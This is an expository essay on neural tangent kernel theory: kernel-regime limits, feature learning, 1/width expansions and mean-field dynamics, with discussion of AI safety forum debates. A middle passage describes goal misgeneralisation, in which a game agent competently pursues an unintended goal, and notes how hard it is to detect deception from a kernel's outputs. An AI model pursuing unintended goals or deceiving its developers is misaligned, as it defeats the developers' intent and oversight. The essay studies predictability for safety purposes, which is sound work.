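Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* that the kernel of one convolutional architecture takes about 300 GPU hours to compute on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images. A simple Gaussian kernel takes less than a minute. They scaled to five million examples, whose kernel matrix took up about 100 terabytes, by spreading the work over many machines and solving the equations iteratively. Approximations to the matrix that needed less computation gave clearly worse accuracy. Lee (2020) found in *Finite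 Versus Infinite Neural Networks* that rounding error also limits a kernel's performance once the dataset passes a critical size.

Adlam and colleagues found a way to forecast average error with less computation. On CIFAR-5m, the test loss of their kernels fell as a power law in the number of training examples over four to five orders of magnitude, so a developer could extrapolate from results on small datasets.

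For an empirical NTK, the number of parameters matters too. In *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026) estimate that a straightforward calculation for a ResNet-50 on the 1.3 million images of ImageNet would take at least 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations and storage for 1.69 × 10¹² numbers, or about 13 terabytes at eight bytes each. On a mid-sized image task, they reduced the computation up to 100,000-fold by replacing the training set with a small synthetic one and compressing the gradients.

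One can avoid the matrix by training the linearised model with ordinary gradient descent, as Lee and colleagues did on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. This is no longer a calculation made before training, and the remaining advantage is that the formula describes where the run will end.

The closed-form solution also depends on squared loss. Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct answer. Under cross-entropy, the linearised model has no such simple formula, and some of its outputs keep growing instead of settling at a target. Lee and colleagues found that the gap between a network and its linearised model could become much larger late in training under this loss. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and large learning rates are both common in practice, and the 2020 study found that both break the match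 between finite networks and kernels.

The learning-curve theory also averages over possible training sets and inputs, so it does not predict the score of one particular applicant. For that, the bank would still need the closed-form solution and the full kernel matrix.

### Predicting which rule a model learns

Average error on familiar data is also a poor guide to what a model will do when conditions change. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) extended the error formula to training and test inputs from different distributions. The extended formula applies to any kernel and agreed with simulations of wide networks, but using it requires knowing the new distribution and the correct answers on it.

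*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 post from a training programme for AI safety researchers, considers a harder version of the problem. An agent learns to play a video game in which a coin always lies at the end of the level. If someone then moves the coin, the agent might go to the coin or to the end of the level. Both rules fit the training data equally well, so which one the agent learns depends on which is simpler for the network. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system remains competent but pursues a goal its developers did not intend.

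The post proposes the kernel's eigenmodes as a precise measure of simplicity. Program length would not work, because a very short program can compute whether a string contains an odd number of ones, yet neural networks struggle to learn this function. The proposed method is to compute the kernel on the training and test inputs together, write down the outputs that each candidate rule would give, and score each list of outputs y by

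Σ(uᵢ·y)² / λᵢ

where the uᵢ are the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix and the λᵢ their eigenvalues. A low score means that the rule relies on strong modes, so the network should prefer it. For the one-neuron network at x = 1 and x = 2, the outputs (1, 1) score 1.3 and the outputs (1, −1) score 37. If the label at x = 1 is 1, the method therefore strongly favours a positive output at x = 2.

The score is calculated as if training were Bayesian updating from a Gaussian prior. This gives the right average prediction for an infinitely wide network, but Lee and colleagues show that the spread of trained networks' predictions around that average does not correspond to any Bayesian posterior.

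The post's verdict on what the method reveals about alignment is "Unfortunately, not too much". In its example, with inputs spread evenly over an interval, most of the eigenmodes were sine waves, and its authors could not see how to express an idea such as deception in those terms. A commenter on the post suggested that realistic problems would have different eigenmodes. Karkada and colleagues' results support this, since their modes for photographs were polynomials. But a polynomial in the principal components of an image is not obviously closer to a concept such as deception. The post's authors had more hope for narrower questions, such as whether a network will treat a lion in snow as more similar to a husky in snow or to a lion in grass.

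The method also failed some simple checks. One author trained a three-layer network on five data points and scored possible outputs at other inputs. In one case the best-scoring output was about 3, where the network's curve had only a slight bump. In another it was on the wrong side of the curve. The author suspected a mistake in the theory or the code, and the discussion did not resolve it.

Another commenter objected that the kernel leaves out feature learning, which is part of why real networks work. The reply was that a theory could predict how a network generalises without describing its internals. This is fair in principle, but the theory would need a kernel that generalises as the trained network does, and the NTK at the start of training often does not.

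Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, have since calculated which of two solutions a kernel will learn in a toy problem. Each training example contains seven input-output pairs produced by a hidden linear rule, plus an eighth input whose output the model must predict. The training data uses only 16 rules. A model can memorise these rules and pick the one that best fits the seven pairs, or it can work out a rule from the pairs. The second solution also works for rules that weren't in the training data.

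In the calculation, the kernel first learns the average of the 16 rules, then something close to the general solution, and finally the memorised one. Its error on unseen rules therefore falls and later rises. The general solution is approximately the part of the memorised one made up of polynomials up to degree three, so a kernel reaches it earlier. Experiments with up to 50,000 examples matched the theory, which extends the curves to a trillion examples.

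Turnbull and Simon could make this calculation because both solutions have explicit formulas that they could break down into eigenmodes. For the game-playing agent, someone would first have to write "go to the coin" and "go to the end of the level" as functions of the images on the screen. The agent's choices also affect which images it sees during training, whereas the closed-form solution assumes a fixed dataset. Deception is even harder because the kernel score depends only on inputs and outputs, and the same output can be honest or deceptive depending on what the system represents internally.

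## What capability is lost in the kernel regime?

In the kernel regime, a network loses the ability to learn from the data which inputs matter and to focus on them, so it may need many more examples. With enough examples, an infinitely wide network in this regime can still approximate any continuous function of a fixed number of inputs. The number of extra examples needed can be small for photographs but prohibitively large for some very simple rules.

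### Three bits out of 1,000

Suppose the bank records 1,000 yes/no answers about each applicant, coded as +1 and −1. The repayment label is the parity (the product) of three of those answers. The bank does not know which three, and there are 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000 possible triples.

The NTK of an infinitely wide, fully connected network depends only on the lengths of two inputs and their inner product, so renumbering the questions does not change the kernel. If all patterns of answers are equally common, the kernel's eigenfunctions are products of answers, and every product of three answers has the same eigenvalue. The kernel therefore gives every triple of questions equal weight, whatever the labels are.

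The conservation theorem of Simon, Dickens and colleagues shows that training on n examples provides at most n units of learning. Because of the symmetry between triples, each gets an equal share, so the correct triple gets at most n/166,167,000. With a million examples, the kernel learns at most 0.6% of the rule. Its average squared error is at least 0.988, compared with 1 for a model that always outputs zero. Learning half of the rule would take at least 83 million examples.

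Far fewer examples are enough to identify the triple. A wrong triple gives the right label for a random applicant half the time, so after 40 examples the expected number of wrong triples that fit them all is 166,167,000/2⁴⁰, or about 0.00015. A program that checked every triple against those examples would almost certainly find the right one. The kernel method cannot use the labels to rule out triples and give more weight to those that remain.

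### What a network that learns features needs

A network can learn from fewer examples than a kernel if training turns its first-layer weights towards the relevant input directions. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, prove this for a two-layer ReLU network whose inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers. The target is a polynomial of degree p that depends on only r directions in the input space. A kernel needs about dᵖ examples, while the network needs about d²r + drᵖ. For d = 1,000, r = 3 and p = 4, ignoring constants, the kernel needs a trillion examples and the network about 3.1 million.

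The saving comes from one step of the training procedure. After subtracting a constant and a linear fit from the labels, the procedure takes one large gradient step on the first layer, with weight decay set to cancel the starting weights so that only the gradient remains. For each neuron, this gradient is roughly the target's average Hessian (its matrix of second derivatives) multiplied by the neuron's starting weights, so it points along the r relevant directions. The procedure then trains only the output layer. This is linear regression on fixed features, as in the kernel regime, but the features now depend on 3 directions instead of 1,000.

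The proof requires the average Hessian to span all r directions. The bank's rule fails this condition because each second derivative of a product of three inputs is either zero or one of the inputs, which averages to zero, so the first step would find none of the directions. The proof also assumes Gaussian inputs, which the bank's are not. Damian and colleagues show that some such condition is necessary. They argue, partly heuristically, that without it gradient descent needs about d^(p/2) examples for some polynomials of a single direction, which is a billion examples when p = 6 and d = 1,000.

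For yes/no inputs, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and Misiakiewicz found a condition, the merged staircase property, that is necessary and nearly sufficient for a two-layer network to learn from a number of examples proportional to d. A target has this property if its terms can be ordered so that each one adds at most one new input, as in x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Once the network has picked out x₁, the term x₁x₂ gives it a signal about x₂, which then helps it find x₃. A kernel doesn't benefit from this ordering and still has to spread its fit across 1,000 single answers, 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples.

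The product x₁x₂x₃ on its own introduces three inputs at once, so it fails the condition. Networks can learn such parities, often after a long period without visible progress, but neither of these bounds guarantees that they will do so efficiently.

In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) compared fully connected networks with their own NTKs on staircase functions. After about 1,000 training examples, the networks' error was orders of magnitude lower than the kernels'.

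Kernel methods can fail to learn even a function computed by a single neuron. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, cite proofs that a one-neuron network can learn such a function from about d log d examples, where d is the input dimension. For d = 1,000, that is about 7,000 examples. A kernel method's error stays above a fixed level if the number of examples grows only as a power of d, however large the power.

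### Why photographs are easier for kernels

Kernels often do well on photographs in practice, although these results might suggest otherwise because photographs have thousands of pixel values. Ghorbani and colleagues' explanation is that images vary mostly along a few directions, such as broad patterns of light and dark, and that the labels depend mostly on the same directions. Because these directions are already prominent in the data, the kernel does not need to learn them.

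In their model, the label depends on d₀ of the d directions, and the inputs vary s times as widely along those directions as along the rest. The kernel behaves as if the data had an effective dimension of

D = max(d₀, d/s²)

and needs about D^ℓ examples to learn a polynomial of degree ℓ. For d = 1,000, d₀ = 10 and s = 10, D is 10, so a cubic function takes roughly 1,000 examples instead of a billion. The theorem describes the limit of large d, so these figures are only orders of magnitude.

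The researchers tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of clothing. On the original images, a two-layer network and the corresponding kernels had similar accuracy. They then added noise to the fine detail of both the training and test images, which spread the variation more evenly across directions. The kernels' accuracy fell rapidly, while the network's fell much less. A kernel that matches a network on a standard image benchmark may therefore do much worse than the network on data such as the bank's, where the irrelevant answers vary as much as the relevant ones.

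### Measured gaps on image classifiers

The first comparisons on CIFAR-10 gave very different estimates of how much accuracy is lost in the kernel regime, depending on the architecture and how well the researchers fitted the kernel. The table gives test accuracies from Chizat and colleagues, who linearised finite networks with a very large output multiplier, and from Lee's 2020 study, which solved for the infinite-width NTK exactly. Ranges cover the standard and NTK parameterizations.

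| Architecture | Linearised model or NTK | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Widened VGG-11 (Chizat and colleagues) | 61.7% | 89.7% |
| Widened ResNet-18 (Chizat and colleagues) | 56.7% | 91.0% |
| Fully connected (Lee) | 58% | 46–48% |
| Convolutional, without pooling (Lee) | 67% | 57–61% |
| Convolutional, with pooling (Lee) | 77% | 80–81% |
| The same, with whitened images (Lee) | 83.2% | 83.8–84.9% |

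The gaps of 28 and 34 points in the first two rows are probably larger than the accuracy lost by fixing the features. Chizat and colleagues' linearised models reached only 61% and 55% accuracy on their own training data, although they had enough parameters to fit it. Many of the kernel's eigenvalues were so small that gradient descent barely changed the corresponding modes. Lee had the same problem with a linearised pooling network, which reached only about 70% on the test set after more than 10 million steps, while the exact solution for the infinite-width version reached 77%.

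With pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image, the ordinary network was only 3 or 4 points ahead of the kernel. Whitening, which evens out the variance of the pixel data, reduced the lead to less than 2 points. Adding cropped and flipped copies of the training images brought the best scores to 86.7% for the network and 83.7% for the kernel.

A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position in an image, so shifting the image shifts the activations. In an infinitely wide network without pooling, this property no longer affects the output. In Lee's tests, a wide network without pooling lost accuracy on shifted images as quickly as a fully connected one, while a narrower network trained with weight decay lost much less. Weight decay and early stopping also raised a finite network without pooling to about 76% accuracy, well above the kernel's 67%.

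Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, varied when linearisation begins. They trained a small ResNet normally for a number of epochs (passes through the data), then trained only its linearised model. Linearising after 3 or 4 epochs cut the test error to a third or less of the error from linearising at the random initial weights. Linearising after 30 to 90 epochs roughly matched 200 epochs of normal training. Some of this improvement comes from the output the network had already learned, which the linearised model keeps as its starting point, so the experiment does not isolate the value of the new features.

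All of these experiments used small images, so they do not show how much accuracy a language model would lose in the kernel regime. Learning from examples in the prompt, an ability associated with language models, does not always require feature learning. A fixed kernel acquired this ability in Turnbull and Simon's toy problem.

### How the gap grows with data

A difference of a few percentage points at one dataset size is weak evidence of the difference with 100 times more data. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) measured how quickly test error falls as the dataset grows. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m and compared it with its empirical NTK at the start of training and its infinite-width NTK. For all three, test error fell roughly as a power of the number of training examples.

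| Model | Exponent | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Empirical NTK at the start | 0.185 | 42 times |

The network kept its advantage when the width, learning rate or optimiser changed. With the number of examples fixed at 4,000, widening the network first lowered its error, then raised it towards that of the infinite-width NTK. The network used the NTK parameterization, so its features could change only because its width was finite.

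Vyas and colleagues extracted kernels from trained networks, but this did not close the gap in exponents. A kernel taken after training on n examples, and fitted to the same n examples, performed about as well as the network. But when they took kernels after training on 16,000 and 64,000 examples and fitted them to datasets of different sizes, the exponents were only about 0.1. To match the network's exponent, the features have to keep improving as the data grows. They dropped the learned output before fitting each kernel, so this is a cleaner test of the features than Fort and colleagues' experiment.

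*How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) offers a theory of when feature learning changes such an exponent. The theory uses a simplified network trained with squared loss on fresh data at every step. The eigenvalues of the network's initial kernel fall as k^(−α), where k is a mode's rank, and the part of the target beyond the first k modes falls as k^(−αβ). When β is small, much of the target lies in modes with small eigenvalues, which makes the task hard for this kernel.

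With a fixed kernel, training for time t learns the modes whose eigenvalues are above about 1/t. These are the first t^(1/α) modes, so the remaining loss is about t^(−β). If β is below 1, fitting the target exactly with the starting features would take infinitely large weights, so in a network that learns features, the weights and the kernel keep growing, which speeds up learning.

Suppose the loss now falls as t^(−χ). Bordelon and colleagues find that the kernel grows as t^(1−χ), so training for time t achieves as much as a fixed kernel would in time t^(2−χ). The loss is then t^(−β(2−χ)), and setting the two exponents equal gives

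χ = 2β / (1 + β)

For β = 0.5, the exponent rises from 0.5 to 0.67, so training ten times as long cuts the loss to 22% of its previous value instead of 32%. For very hard tasks, with β close to zero, the exponent nearly doubles. If β is above 1, the kernel stops growing and the exponent stays at β, although feature learning can still lower the loss by a constant factor.

The exponent for model size does not change in either case. In this model, training can reweight and combine the network's initial features but cannot add features outside their span. The return on computation still improves for hard tasks. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, the loss falls as the 0.40 power of computation instead of the 0.33 power, so 1,000 times more computation leaves 6% of the loss instead of 10%. The best model size also grows faster with the budget, so a developer who planned a large run from the kernel theory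 would make the model too small.

The improvement can take a long time to appear. If the features learn slowly, at a rate γ relative to the output weights, the new exponent takes over only after a time of about γ^(−1/(1−χ)). For β = 0.5 and γ = 0.01, that is about a million units of training time. A shorter run could look like kernel learning and give a misleading extrapolation.

The predicted exponents matched those of four-layer networks fitting functions on a circle and networks trained on a million synthetic handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5m, the loss first followed the prediction and then fell faster. Bordelon and colleagues argue that real datasets usually have β below 1, which would put them among the tasks where feature learning helps.

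The starting kernel may still predict which tasks or architectures will do better. In Bordelon and colleagues' theory, an architecture that beats another in the kernel regime also beats it when both learn features, though they say this needs more testing. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (2021) reports a related experimental result for tasks. Ranking tasks by how well their targets aligned with a network's empirical NTK before training gave a good prediction of which would be harder for the trained network.

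### Can learning carry over to a new task?

Developers often train a network on one task and then adapt it to another with less data. *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* argues that networks in the kernel regime cannot benefit from this. Training on the first task leaves the hidden features and the NTK unchanged, so training on the second task starts with the same kernel as a randomly initialized network.

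A commenter on the essay objected that some combinations of activations do change, even if individual neurons do not. The author agreed this was possible but replied that it would not help, because the fixed kernel determines everything the network learns next. The commenter also pointed out that training on the first task changes the network's starting output for the next one, which can speed up training and affect which of many possible solutions the network reaches. The author then weakened the claim, saying that the kernel regime does "the minimal amount of transfer learning possible".

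The closed-form solution gives this minimum. For the second task, the output learned on the first replaces the random starting output, and the rest of the formula stays the same. The first task therefore helps only if its output is close to the second target. The earlier kernel learns 9% of a weak mode from 100 examples. If the second target has weight 1 on that mode, the average remaining error on the mode is 0.91 when the network starts from zero. If the network has already fully learned the same target, the error is 0. If it has instead learned a target with the opposite sign, the error is 1.82, so the earlier training did harm, even though a feature that detects the mode would be equally useful for both signs.

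Damian and colleagues prove that learned features can transfer in this stronger sense. Once their network has found the r relevant directions from about d²r examples, retraining the output layer on any other degree-p polynomial of those directions requires about rᵖ examples, regardless of d. For r = 3 and p = 4, that is on the order of 81 examples.

Two other objections are harder to settle by proof. One is that a large random network might already contain something like a car detector, since researchers have found subnetworks of random networks that perform as well as a trained network. But a useful feature also needs more weight than the others. In the parity problem, a wide enough random network contains neurons that respond mainly to the right three answers, but the kernel gives the same weight to neurons that respond to any other triple. Finding a good subnetwork requires a search that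 kernel-regime training does not perform.

The other objection is that kernels had matched networks on many tasks, so it would be odd for transfer to rely on something that played no part in learning the original task. The author replied that those tasks were simple and that kernels tended not to match networks on harder ones. Vyas and colleagues later measured exponents that support the author, since feature learning also helped on the original task once there was enough data.

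The argument applies only to networks that were in the kernel regime from the start. A model linearised around pretrained weights keeps the features learned in pretraining, so its accuracy has to be assessed separately.

### Where fixed features do as well or better

In the fully connected row of the table, fixed features beat feature learning by 10 points or more. Large learning rates, weight decay and early stopping narrowed the gap, but the networks caught up only when Lee averaged the outputs of 64 of them, which reached 58%. The kernel's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from removing the randomness of the starting weights, and an ensemble can get the same benefit without giving up feature learning.

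Features designed for images can also do much better than the NTK of an ordinary network. Chizat and colleagues cite fixed features that reached 82% and 84% on CIFAR-10, more than 20 points above their own linearised networks. Lee lists a kernel built from a convolutional architecture that reached 89.8%, though its designers tuned it on the test set. These results suggest that people can sometimes supply the knowledge that a network would otherwise have to gain through feature learning. Göring and colleagues, citing 2022 work by Petrini and co-authors, make the similar point that a network can generalise well with little change in its features if the starting kernel already suits the task.

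They also question whether larger changes in features mean better features. They measured the strength of feature learning by how much the empirical NTK changed during training, and its value by how much lower the network's error was than the NTK's. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network's kernel changed about as much with shuffled labels as with real ones, even though shuffling left nothing to learn except the individual examples. Another measure, based on how few last-layer features account for 95% of the output, also didn't distinguish real labels from shuffled ones.

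These results show that a network can change its features a great deal without learning anything that generalises. They do not show that fixed features would have been enough, and the NTK failed on the staircase functions in the same study. On CIFAR-10, the NTK of a wide ResNet performed about as well as the network up to about 10,000 examples. So if an auditor finds that a network's kernel has moved far from its starting point, they can conclude that the linearised model no longer describes the network, but not that the network has learned anything useful.

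## Can the outcome of feature learning be calculated?

Theorists can calculate the result of training exactly for a few kinds of network that learn features, and numerically for some others, but they have no general formula like the one for the kernel regime. In October 2022, users of the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, discussed whether the lack of such a formula makes feature learning a problem for safety.

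*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) calculates what networks of finite width learn under the NTK parameterization. In a discussion of the book, a commenter objected that training a network this way is "shooting yourself in the foot", because µP lets networks learn features at any width. Dan Roberts replied, with a smiley, that someone interested in safety might be shooting themselves in the foot by using µP, because µP networks are "strongly coupled" and the book's method cannot calculate where their training ends. The commenter answered that the method becomes more accurate only as the network approaches the kernel limit, so the gain in predictability is proportional to "how much I'm crippling its learning capabilities".

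### The expansion in 1/width

The book's method starts from the kernel regime and adds corrections. In a network of finite width, the NTK changes during training, at a rate set by what Roberts and Yaida call its differential, or dNTK. The dNTK depends on three inputs instead of two, because it describes how a training step on one example changes the similarity between two other inputs. The dNTK also changes during training, at a rate set by quantities that depend on four inputs, and so on without end.

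At infinite width and fixed depth, the dNTK vanishes and the chain stops at the NTK. At width n and depth L, the dNTK and the four-input quantities change the result by order L/n, and everything further along the chain contributes about (L/n)². Roberts and Yaida keep terms up to order L/n and drop the smaller ones. In outline, they take the kernel solution, calculate how much the kernel would change during training toward that solution, and correct the output for that change.

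This gives a formula for the trained function that accounts for feature learning. The formula requires the architecture, the starting weights, the training set and the learning algorithm. The algorithm matters because the correction is a sum over training steps. An infinitely wide network trained on squared loss, by contrast, reaches the same function under a range of algorithms.

The formula still describes a kind of regression, but the explanatory variables now depend on the data. In the linearised model they are the entries of ∇f(x; θ₀). If training changes the parameters by Δ, and H(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, they become approximately

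∇f(x; θ₀) + H(x)Δ

The extra term represents feature learning. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) describes the same step in terms of interactions between neurons. These interactions vanish at infinite width, so a network with fewer neurons needs a more complicated description.

The linear network f(x) = (α/n)·(a₁w₁ + … + aₙwₙ)·x shows when such a series works. When it learns a target of 1 at x = 1, its kernel grows by a factor of √(1 + 1/α²), which expands to

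1 + 1/(2α²) − 1/(8α⁴) + …

Under the NTK rule, α = √n, so this is a series in 1/n. At a width of 100, the kernel grows by 0.5%. The first correction captures this growth with an error of about 0.001%.

Under the mean-field rule, α = 1 at every width. The first correction gives a kernel growth of 50% when the kernel actually grows by 41%, and since α stays the same, widening the network does not reduce this error. At α = 0.1, the kernel grows tenfold, but the first correction gives a factor of 51, and adding the second makes the total negative. Physicists call a system strongly coupled when its parts influence one another too much for a series of small corrections to work. This network is strongly coupled at α = 0.1, but the square root still gives its final kernel exactly.

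### Are practical networks in the range where the series works?

The commenter doubted that the expansion could describe practical networks without an infeasible number of terms. Roberts and Yaida answered that many practical networks, from simple fully connected ones to the language model GPT-3, seem to perform well with a depth-to-width ratio of about 0.01, or 0.1 at most. Cutting off the series after the leading correction leaves an error of the order of the ratio squared, between 0.0001 and 0.01, so they expected that correction to be fairly accurate.

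They said more feature learning is not always better, because a higher ratio also makes training depend more on the random initial weights. An information-theory calculation in the book puts the best ratio within the range where the series works.

This defence is reasonable for the networks the book mainly analyses, which are fully connected and use the NTK parameterization. It is weaker for GPT-3, a residual network with attention layers, where a small depth-to-width ratio does not have the same meaning. The ratio is also not the relevant quantity under other parameterizations. In the family of scaling rules that Yaida published soon afterwards, the size of the correction for a network of depth L and width n is L/n^(1 − s), which equals L under µP (s = 1).

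Roberts had defended the NTK parameterization as close to what practitioners use, but how close it is depends on the learning rate. With cross-entropy loss, deep fully connected networks of width n under the standard parameterization can train at learning rates of about 1/√n, well above the 1/n that leads to the kernel regime. At these higher rates, all their hidden layers keep learning features at infinite width.

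The error estimate also supports the commenter's point. If the neglected terms are tiny because L/n is 0.01, the feature learning that the formula captures is itself a correction of about 1%, ignoring constants that depend on the data and the length of training. But feature learning can have large effects. Vyas and colleagues found that a convolutional network needed far less extra data than its starting kernel to halve its error. The kernel may have changed a lot, or small changes in it may have mattered greatly for weak modes. In either case, the leading correction might not be enough.

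The commenter also argued against the NTK parameterization on the grounds that extra neurons should improve a network, so a rule under which they don't is probably a bad one. Atanasov and colleagues likewise observe in *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* that among networks that learn features, wider ones tend to perform better, and that the NTK parameterization fails to capture this.

The commenter was less accurate in explaining why feature learning is lost, claiming that the early layers of a very wide network receive smaller and smaller updates until only the last layer is really training. Under the standard parameterization with a learning rate of 1/n, the updates vanish only for the first layer of weights. The weights between hidden layers still contribute as much to the NTK as the output weights do. The network loses feature learning because no layer's activations move far, although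 most layers are still training.

### Following a population of neurons

µP and the mean-field parameterization need a different kind of mathematics, which does not assume that the features move only slightly. The simplest case is a two-layer network whose output is the average of a·tanh(wx) over its neurons. Suppose it trains on one example, x, and let e be the target minus the current output. With very small steps and a suitable unit of time, each neuron's weights change at the rates

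da/dt = e·tanh(wx)

dw/dt = e·a·x·(1 − tanh²(wx))

With more examples, the right-hand sides become sums. A neuron's movement depends on the other neurons only through e, which depends on their average. Physicists call this a mean field, because the average replaces all the individual interactions. As the width grows, the pairs (a, w) form a smooth distribution, and random differences from initialisation average out. The distribution then evolves deterministically from its starting shape.

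*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, an April 2026 essay, credits four groups with working this out around 2018. For a few years, the theory covered only two-layer networks, and it was unclear how to extend it to deeper ones.

Without the tanh, the evolution of the distribution has an exact solution. Plot each neuron as a point, with a on one axis and w on the other, and let the starting weights form a round Gaussian cloud. Training at x = 1 towards a target of 1 stretches the cloud along the line a = w and squeezes it along the line a = −w. Both happen by the same factor, which at infinite width is the square root of

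1/α + √(1 + 1/α²)

Under the mean-field rule, this factor is 1.55, so the cloud becomes a clear ellipse. Under the NTK rule at a width of 10,000, the factor is 1.005, so the cloud hardly changes shape. The solution gives the final distribution of all the weights in both cases.

With the tanh, one usually has to track the distribution numerically. The obvious method is to follow a large sample of neurons, but their equations of motion are those of gradient descent on a wide network, so for two layers the theory saves little computation over training the network. It has been more useful for proofs, such as results on when the loss converges.

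### Kernels that change over time

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) presented a version for deep networks in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, five months before the forum discussion. They track two kernels for each hidden layer instead of the weights. The feature kernel Φ(t, s) compares the layer's activations on one input at time t with those on another input at time s. The gradient kernel G(t, s) does the same for the gradients that pass back through the layer.

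The NTK at any moment of training is the sum, over layers, of each layer's feature kernel multiplied by the next layer's gradient kernel. It determines how the network's output on any input changes during training, whether or not that input was in the training set. In principle, the bank could therefore calculate an applicant's score under feature learning.

The calculation requires the architecture, the inner products between all the inputs, the targets, the loss and a number γ₀ for the strength of feature learning. Setting γ₀ to 0 gives the fixed NTK, and setting it to 1 gives the µP limit of Yang and Hu. At infinite width, the neurons in a layer are independent draws from a single distribution. The signal that enters a neuron has the form

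h(t) = u(t) + γ₀ × (the accumulated effect of training up to time t)

where u(t) is a Gaussian random function that comes from the starting weights. The kernels determine the distribution of h, but the kernels are themselves averages over that distribution, so neither can be calculated without the other. Bordelon and Pehlevan solve for both by iteration. They start with a guess for the kernels, sample the histories of many neurons from the resulting distribution, and average over the sample to get better kernels. They repeat this until the kernels agree with the distribution they produce, which is why they call the theory self-consistent.

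Yang and Hu's exact method for the same limit takes exponential time, while this method takes polynomial time. It still needs much more memory than a fixed kernel. For P examples and T time steps, each kernel has (PT)² entries instead of P², because it covers every pair of examples at every pair of time steps. With 1,000 examples and 100 steps, that is 10 billion entries, or 80 gigabytes at eight bytes each. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and the same number of steps, each kernel would take 200 terabytes. Bordelon and Pehlevan mention another group's infinite-width theory that can handle CIFAR-10, but it applies to a modified form of gradient descent.

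They compared their solutions with finite networks of various widths and depths, trained at various strengths of feature learning, and found that the solutions predicted training well. They also tested simpler approximations, including the fixed NTK and an expansion that keeps only the leading correction for feature learning. Each was inaccurate in some settings where the self-consistent solution was still accurate.

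These results are evidence against the commenter's reply as a general claim. The leading-order expansion becomes less accurate as feature learning grows stronger, but the self-consistent equations do not necessarily. Their main drawback is the extra computation needed if the kernels change at all, and the kernels have the same number of entries for every γ₀ above zero.

A more basic limitation is that the theory takes the width to infinity while holding the number of examples and the training time fixed. Simon and colleagues note that the widths of real models are far smaller than their datasets. A network with unlimited parameters and a fixed dataset can fit the data perfectly, so infinite-width limits of this kind cannot explain how a language model's loss falls as the model grows.

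### Models with exact solutions

For deep linear networks, the self-consistent equations reduce to matrix algebra and no sampling is necessary. An older solution, by Saxe and co-authors in 2014, is simpler still. Simon and colleagues explain that it requires inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and starting weights aligned with the task. The task then splits into modes that the network learns independently. In a network with two layers of weights, suppose both layers start with equal strength in a mode. The strength u that the network has learned so far then follows

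du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where s is the strength of that mode in the target. Starting from a small value u₀, the network has learned half of the mode at time ln(s/u₀ − 1)/(2s). If u₀ is 0.001, this is 1.04 for a mode of strength 4 and 3.45 for a mode of strength 1. A model linearised at the same start would learn the two modes at the same relative rate, so here a short formula predicts an effect of feature learning that the kernel regime lacks.

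Networks with quadratic activations can compute somewhat more than deep linear networks, which can only compute linear functions of their input. If each neuron outputs (w·x)² and the network averages over its neurons, the output is xᵀMx, where M is the average of the matrices wwᵀ. If x has 1,000 dimensions, M has 500,500 distinct entries, however many neurons there are. With Gaussian inputs and unlimited data, the equation for training M involves only M and the target, so nobody needs to track individual neurons. Simon and colleagues cite work that derived the exact training dynamics and scaling laws of two-layer networks of this kind.

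The third well-studied case is the multi-index target, which depends on only a few directions in the input space, like the polynomials of Damian and colleagues. Theorists describe training using the overlaps between the neurons' weights and the relevant directions. For example, suppose a single neuron with a weight vector of fixed length learns a function of one direction in a 1,000-dimensional input space. With Gaussian inputs, its expected loss depends only on the angle between its weights and that direction, so one equation for the angle replaces 1,000 equations for the weights.

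These solutions show how a network finds relevant directions and in what order it learns parts of a task. But most assume a convenient starting point or Gaussian inputs, and a bank's records would not be Gaussian. Simon and colleagues say that each solvable model captures part of nonlinear learning and that no unified framework has emerged.

### A closed formula and a prediction

A general µP network may be predictable even though, as Roberts rightly said, nobody can write a closed-form solution for the end of its training. Three bodies moving under gravity have no general closed-form solution either, yet astronomers calculate eclipses centuries ahead by advancing the equations in small steps. Bordelon and Pehlevan's method similarly makes numerical predictions for small feature-learning problems. A developer might also extrapolate from smaller runs without using equations, if runs agree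 with one another closely enough.

A closed formula can also require too much computation to be useful, as the kernel-regime formula often does for large datasets. For many practical purposes, training the network and measuring what it does would take less computation.

To be useful for safety, a theory would therefore have to provide something that training and testing do not. Someone in the forum discussion suggested that the shifted features in Roberts and Yaida's formula might be better units for interpretability than individual neurons. But there are about as many of these features as weights, and nobody in the discussion showed that they correspond to concepts a person would recognise. The April 2026 essay's author became more optimistic about mean-field theory because it had led to µP, a practical success. However, the author told a commenter that µP itself is not relevant to safety,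 except perhaps in discouraging people from using the NTK as their toy model.

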